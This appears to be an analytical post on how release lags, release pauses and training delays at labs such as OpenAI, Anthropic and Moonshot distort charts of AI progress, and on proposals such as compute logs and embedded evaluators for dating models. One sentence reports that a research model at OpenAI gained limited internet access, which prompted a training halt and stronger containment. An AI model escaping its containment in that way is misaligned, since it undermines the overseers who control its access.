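METR has since become less definite about the size of the acceleration. Techkoll, a Swedish technology site, reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR now says loss has been falling roughly 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, depending on how METR fits the trend. With the later slope fixed at 0.156 a year, that range corresponds to an earlier slope between 0.016 and 0.039. Small changes in the earlier slope change the ratio a lot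 because that slope is close to zero, since many releases in that period had nearly the same loss.

### No matching break in capability scores

If OpenAI's base models suddenly started improving seven times faster, its products might be expected to do so too. But in a research note of 5 December, METR says that neither the ECI nor its own capabilities index, the MCI, has a break at the corresponding time. A dating error is unlikely to explain the missing break, at least for the ECI, because Epoch also dates models by release, and a better base model reaches the public on the same day as the product built on it.

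METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use the text they write while working on a problem. Improving this skill can raise benchmark scores with little change in the base model's loss, and OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much of their performance comes from this skill and how much from pretraining. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

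The ECI sped up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while OpenAI's loss stayed almost flat. Kaplan likewise says that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on capability measures but almost no change in loss. In 2026 the ECI kept rising at a similar pace, but more of the gains may have come from pretraining. A break in the loss curve is therefore poor evidence of an equally large break in what the models can do.

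### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published next to OpenAI's on 4 December, also falls over time, but with a less distinct bend. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. METR thinks the bend may be less distinct partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. The companies used different test data, so their losses aren't directly comparable.

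The comparison suggests that OpenAI's sevenfold figure is so high largely because its loss was nearly flat in the years before the break. If the loss had fallen by 0.06 a year in that period, the same pace in 2026 would have been only 2.6 times as fast. The flat years may have come from reusing old bases, failed attempts to scale up or a change of tokenizer, all of which are peculiar to OpenAI. The smaller bend at Anthropic can't have the same causes, so it is better evidence that pretraining sped up across the industry, although METR finds that bend less clear.

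OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves may date models differently. The capability chart in Kaplan's post reportedly places Claude Fable 5.2 in September, about two months before its release. If Anthropic's loss curve uses the same dates, its points are closer to the end of training than OpenAI's are. A break in the same month at both companies would then appear about two months earlier on Anthropic's curve.

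Cotra and Denain also discuss what other data would help interpret OpenAI's curve. Knowing which base model each release uses and when that base finished pretraining would be enough to settle the question of dating. Both companies could add these facts to their charts without revealing anything about their methods.

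## Release lags that differ between labs and grow during pauses

Release lags also affect comparisons between labs. The most common comparison is between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Analysts usually measure the gap in months by subtracting one release date from another, so the result includes any difference in how long the two labs waited before releasing their models.

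### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed frontier

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first had an equal or higher score to when the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. Kimi was still the best open-weight model when Raschka wrote on 3 December, and the gap had grown to 93 days.

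Moonshot took 64 days to catch up. On 3 December, the capabilities of the best downloadable model were 93 days old, and that number grows by one every day until a better open-weight model comes out. If open-weight labs set a new record every four months and were always 64 days behind when they did, the gap would average about 125 days.

Kimi also has an earlier date, 23 October. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that programmers could use the model through Moonshot's paid service from that day, with the weights to follow by 4 November.

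| Date used for Kimi | Days since the release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
|---|---|
| 23 October, launch of the paid service | 52 |
| 4 November, release of the weights | 64 |
| 3 December, the day Raschka wrote | 93 |

The end of pretraining would be a poor date to use for Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), Moonshot made the model by giving more post-training to Kimi K3, which it had released in July. Pairing K3.1 Pro's score with the date of its base model would put Moonshot at least a month ahead of Anthropic.

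The gap also depends on the index. On Artificial Analysis's better-known Intelligence Index, Willison reports 55 points for Kimi and 53 for Fable 5.1. Only Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead of Kimi. Anthropic released it in September, so the gap at Kimi's launch would be between three and seven and a half weeks. Raschka preferred the Progress Index because the tests behind the Intelligence Index change from version to version.

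Kimi K3 was closer to the closed frontier at release than many open-weight models have been. By Raschka's method, it was 95 days behind, compared with 71 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI finds that the gap has averaged four months, or 8 points, since January 2026.

Those two numbers don't fit a steady trend, because 8 points take about seven months at 14 points a year. A method like Raschka's can produce this kind of mismatch because the closed frontier rises in steps. Suppose the closed record goes from 150 to 156 in a single release and an open-weight model then scores 151. The open model's lag is counted from the release of the 156-point model, even though the open model scores 5 points lower. The lag in time can therefore understate the gap in capability.

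Estimates of the lag in hacking skills are mostly longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* came out on 16 October 2026, a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro was released, so it does not cover that model. The UK's AI Security Institute tested open and closed models and matched those that performed similarly. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro level with closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months.

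### When the leading lab waits longer

All these estimates compare public releases. If $L_{\text{open}}$ and $L_{\text{closed}}$ are the two labs' release lags, then

$$G_{\text{public}} = G_{\text{training}} + L_{\text{open}} - L_{\text{closed}}$$

where $G$ is the gap between two equally good models. If the closed lab waits longer before release, the public gap is smaller than the gap between the days the labs finished training.

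DeepSeek-R1 shows how large the difference could be. DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. OpenAI had been working on reasoning models since at least autumn 2023. If OpenAI already had a model as good as o1-preview three months before that release, and DeepSeek released R1 two weeks after finishing it, the gap between training dates was 207 days, or nearly seven months.

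The possible range is narrower for Kimi. Fable 5.1's training data runs to June 2026, so Anthropic can't have finished the model much more than three months before releasing it. If we count from the launch of Moonshot's paid service, the training gap was therefore at most about 144 days, minus the time Moonshot took to launch Kimi after finishing it.

A change in the public gap is just as hard to interpret. Epoch AI earlier estimated an average gap of three months and 7 points, compared with four months and 8 points now. Open-weight labs may have fallen further behind, but closed labs could also have added the extra month by releasing their models a month sooner.

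Raschka acknowledges that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, knows how good his own company's private models are. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That would allow a training gap well above three months, but the figure is an upper limit, and Amodei does not specify which dates he is comparing.

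The public gap is still the right one for judging when criminals could get a downloadable model, but comparing Chinese and American research requires the training gap.

### Lags that labs have disclosed

An analyst who knew each lab's typical lag could correct for the differences. But there is little published evidence on these lags, and most of it covers only part of the time between training and release.

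| Model | Interval | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | End of pretraining to release | 7 months |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | End of post-training to release | 4 days to a little over 3 months |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | First public report of safety tests to release | 2 to 9 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Date in the identifier to release | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | First wide use by staff to announcement | 42 days |
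| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | End of training to release | at most about 3 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Month reported from Anthropic's own chart to release | 40 to 69 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Launch of the paid service to release of the weights | 12 days |

Anthropic's 8 days and 42 days measure different things, as do OpenAI's 7 months and 2 to 9 weeks, so these figures shouldn't be averaged by lab. They make a lag of one to three months plausible for a finished model, with pretraining ending earlier still. They don't show that OpenAI usually waits longer than Anthropic, or that either company's lag has grown since 2023.

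The range for Astra comes from OpenAI's posts. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did and that OpenAI needed stronger safeguards before release. Astra was public by 23 October, when Willison compared its score with Kimi's. OpenAI must have had a version to test before 18 August, so the full lag may have been longer, though that version may not have been the finished model.

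Astra was the first OpenAI model at that level. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for much the same reason. If labs keep spending longer on safeguards for more capable models, charts that date models by release will understate the pace of progress.

### A pause on releases

Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Training continues on a delayed schedule, so the release lag of any model Anthropic finishes during the pause will grow until the pause ends.

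OpenAI is still releasing models, but each must now pass one review before staff can use it and another before customers can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment.

If a finished model simply waits during a review, the lag between the end of training and release grows. If OpenAI sends the model back for more safety training after the review, training also ends later, so only the lag between pretraining and release is sure to grow.

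To see how a growing lag affects a chart, suppose a lab gains a steady 14 points a year while its release lag grows from two months to eight over one year of training.

| Month training ends | Lag, months | Month of release | Points gained since the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 | 9.3 |
| 12 | 8 | 20 | 14.0 |

The lab made 14 points of progress in 12 months, but the public sees it spread over 18 months. A chart that uses release dates therefore shows 9.3 points a year, a third less than the 14 on a chart that uses training dates.

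If the lag then stays at eight months, the public slope returns to 14 points a year. If the lag instead falls back to two months over the following year of training, the lab releases another 14 points of progress in six months. The public slope is then 28 points a year, three times what it was during the slowdown. Someone who fitted a bent line to these releases would find an acceleration, although the lab's pace had never changed.

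A complete stop in releases makes the steps in Anthropic's public line sharper. The line stays flat during the pause, and the first release afterwards shows all the accumulated progress at once. Other labs can still advance the industry's public frontier, so it should flatten less than Anthropic's line.

In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model was already 6.9 points above Claude Fable 5.2 on Kaplan's chart, or almost three months of progress at METR's rate of 29 points a year. If Anthropic kept up that rate and released nothing for another six months, the difference would grow to about 21 points.

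A release pause will also make open-weight models look closer to the frontier. Fable 5.2 led the closed models on 3 December with 368 points on Raschka's chart. If no closed lab releases anything better, an open-weight model that scores 369 will count as ahead of the closed frontier, however good Anthropic's unreleased models are by then.

An analyst charting these months could treat a paused lab's best public score as a minimum for what the lab can build. Fitting a line to that score as though it came from the lab's best model would make a release policy look like a slowdown in research.

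### Delays to training

Some of the autumn's pauses affected training itself. Amodei also discloses in his essay that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment, and no incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed training with stronger containment, which it described on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

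These delays change the training completion date, so they appear on both kinds of chart. They are also small. At 14 points a year, six weeks amount to 1.6 points and OpenAI's eleven days to 0.4, while the 90% interval for a single model on the ECI can be almost 6 points wide. The real loss of progress is probably smaller still, because researchers can keep improving their methods while a training run is on hold. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that Anthropic's six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

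A chart that dates models by release can't separate training delays from delays between training and release. If Anthropic starts training its next model six weeks late and then holds the release another six weeks for better filters, the model appears 12 weeks late, although only the first six weeks came from the training schedule.

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make later models more capable. The wait doesn't have to delay the model's release, and it doesn't change the date its training ended. But it can slow the training of later models, because researchers have to keep using older, weaker ones during the wait.

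Forecasters expect this indirect effect to be larger than the effect of the training delay. The next table gives their estimates for waits that labs would apply throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development. Lifland estimates the delay until AI can fully automate AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay until superintelligence.

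| Wait before using a model for research | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Both use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay isn't greater because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. If they are right, a chart of training dates should have a somewhat lower slope under a waiting period, even if every lab kept its release lag the same.

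The wait also creates two internal availability dates. Staff might start using a model for safety testing on one day and for capabilities research two weeks later. The second date is the right one for estimating how much AI is helping a lab's researchers. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) covers some waits that apply only inside the lab and others that also apply to customers. Under an internal-only wait, customers could be using a model before the lab's own capabilities researchers, reversing the usual order of the dates.

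Future rules may delay training further. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that labs should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. A lab that stopped a run until the documents were ready would finish training the model later.

### What outsiders could learn about dates

Several proposals from the same autumn would let outsiders see more of what happens before release. Their main purpose is to help governments and the public judge or slow the pace of AI development, so they would reveal the dates of individual models only as a by-product.

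Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic has published a snapshot of all three. Repeated snapshots could show a lab moving computing power away from research during a pause, which would help distinguish a real slowdown from a longer wait before release. They would not show when any model finished training. Kaplan's December charts are more useful for that because they place internal models in particular months.

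Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with much the same access as its staff, could find the exact dates. Amodei wants the law to require them at every frontier company, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for OpenAI's pilot.

The public might learn the dates late or not at all. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's assessment, and OpenAI's protocols include disclosure periods. A training date published six months late could still be used to refit an old trend, but it would be little help in working out whether a lab had slowed down last month.

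Amodei's proposed law would also create records useful for dating models. The outline Lifland quotes would require a company to complete a risk assessment each time it began training a new frontier model or deploying one internally. If dated, these assessments would show roughly when training started and when staff got access, but not when training ended. The outline requires public disclosure of serious incidents but does not mention publishing the assessments.

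The most detailed proposal is Dean and Larsen (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would log every job it runs on its chips, and an outside auditor would check the log. Whenever staff or customers used a model, the log would record the model and the time. The auditor could then calculate the time between internal availability and release from the dates of the model's first internal entry and first customer entry.

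The end of training would be harder to find. Logs of research jobs, including training runs, would record the time, the code and the data, but they have no field for the model's name. The auditor would have to work out which run produced which model, and which of that run's checkpoints counted as the finished model.

A supplement to the proposal discusses using the same logs to verify waiting periods. The entry for each internal use of a model would point to any research jobs the model launched, so an auditor could check whether a lab had used it for research before its wait was over. Here too, the lab and the auditor would need to agree on what counts as a new model. Lifland's estimates for the 60 to 90 day wait assume that it applies to every incremental improvement, but a rule that covered only new base models would leave out many of those improvements.

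Little of this would reach the public under Dean and Larsen's plan. The regular disclosures, perhaps every two weeks, would give the shares of computing power, the method, the likely error and a random sample of projects unrelated to capabilities, but not model dates. Dean and Larsen think additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat, but that figure applies to computing power and doesn't show how accurate a date would be.

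Labs can also publish dates without new laws or auditors. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 included the month the model finished training, and Anthropic gave the day its staff first used Mythos Preview. If every system card included both dates, analysts could calculate release lags for most new models from the major labs. Models that a lab never releases often have no system card, so analysts would still need to get their dates from evaluators or occasional disclosures like Kaplan's.
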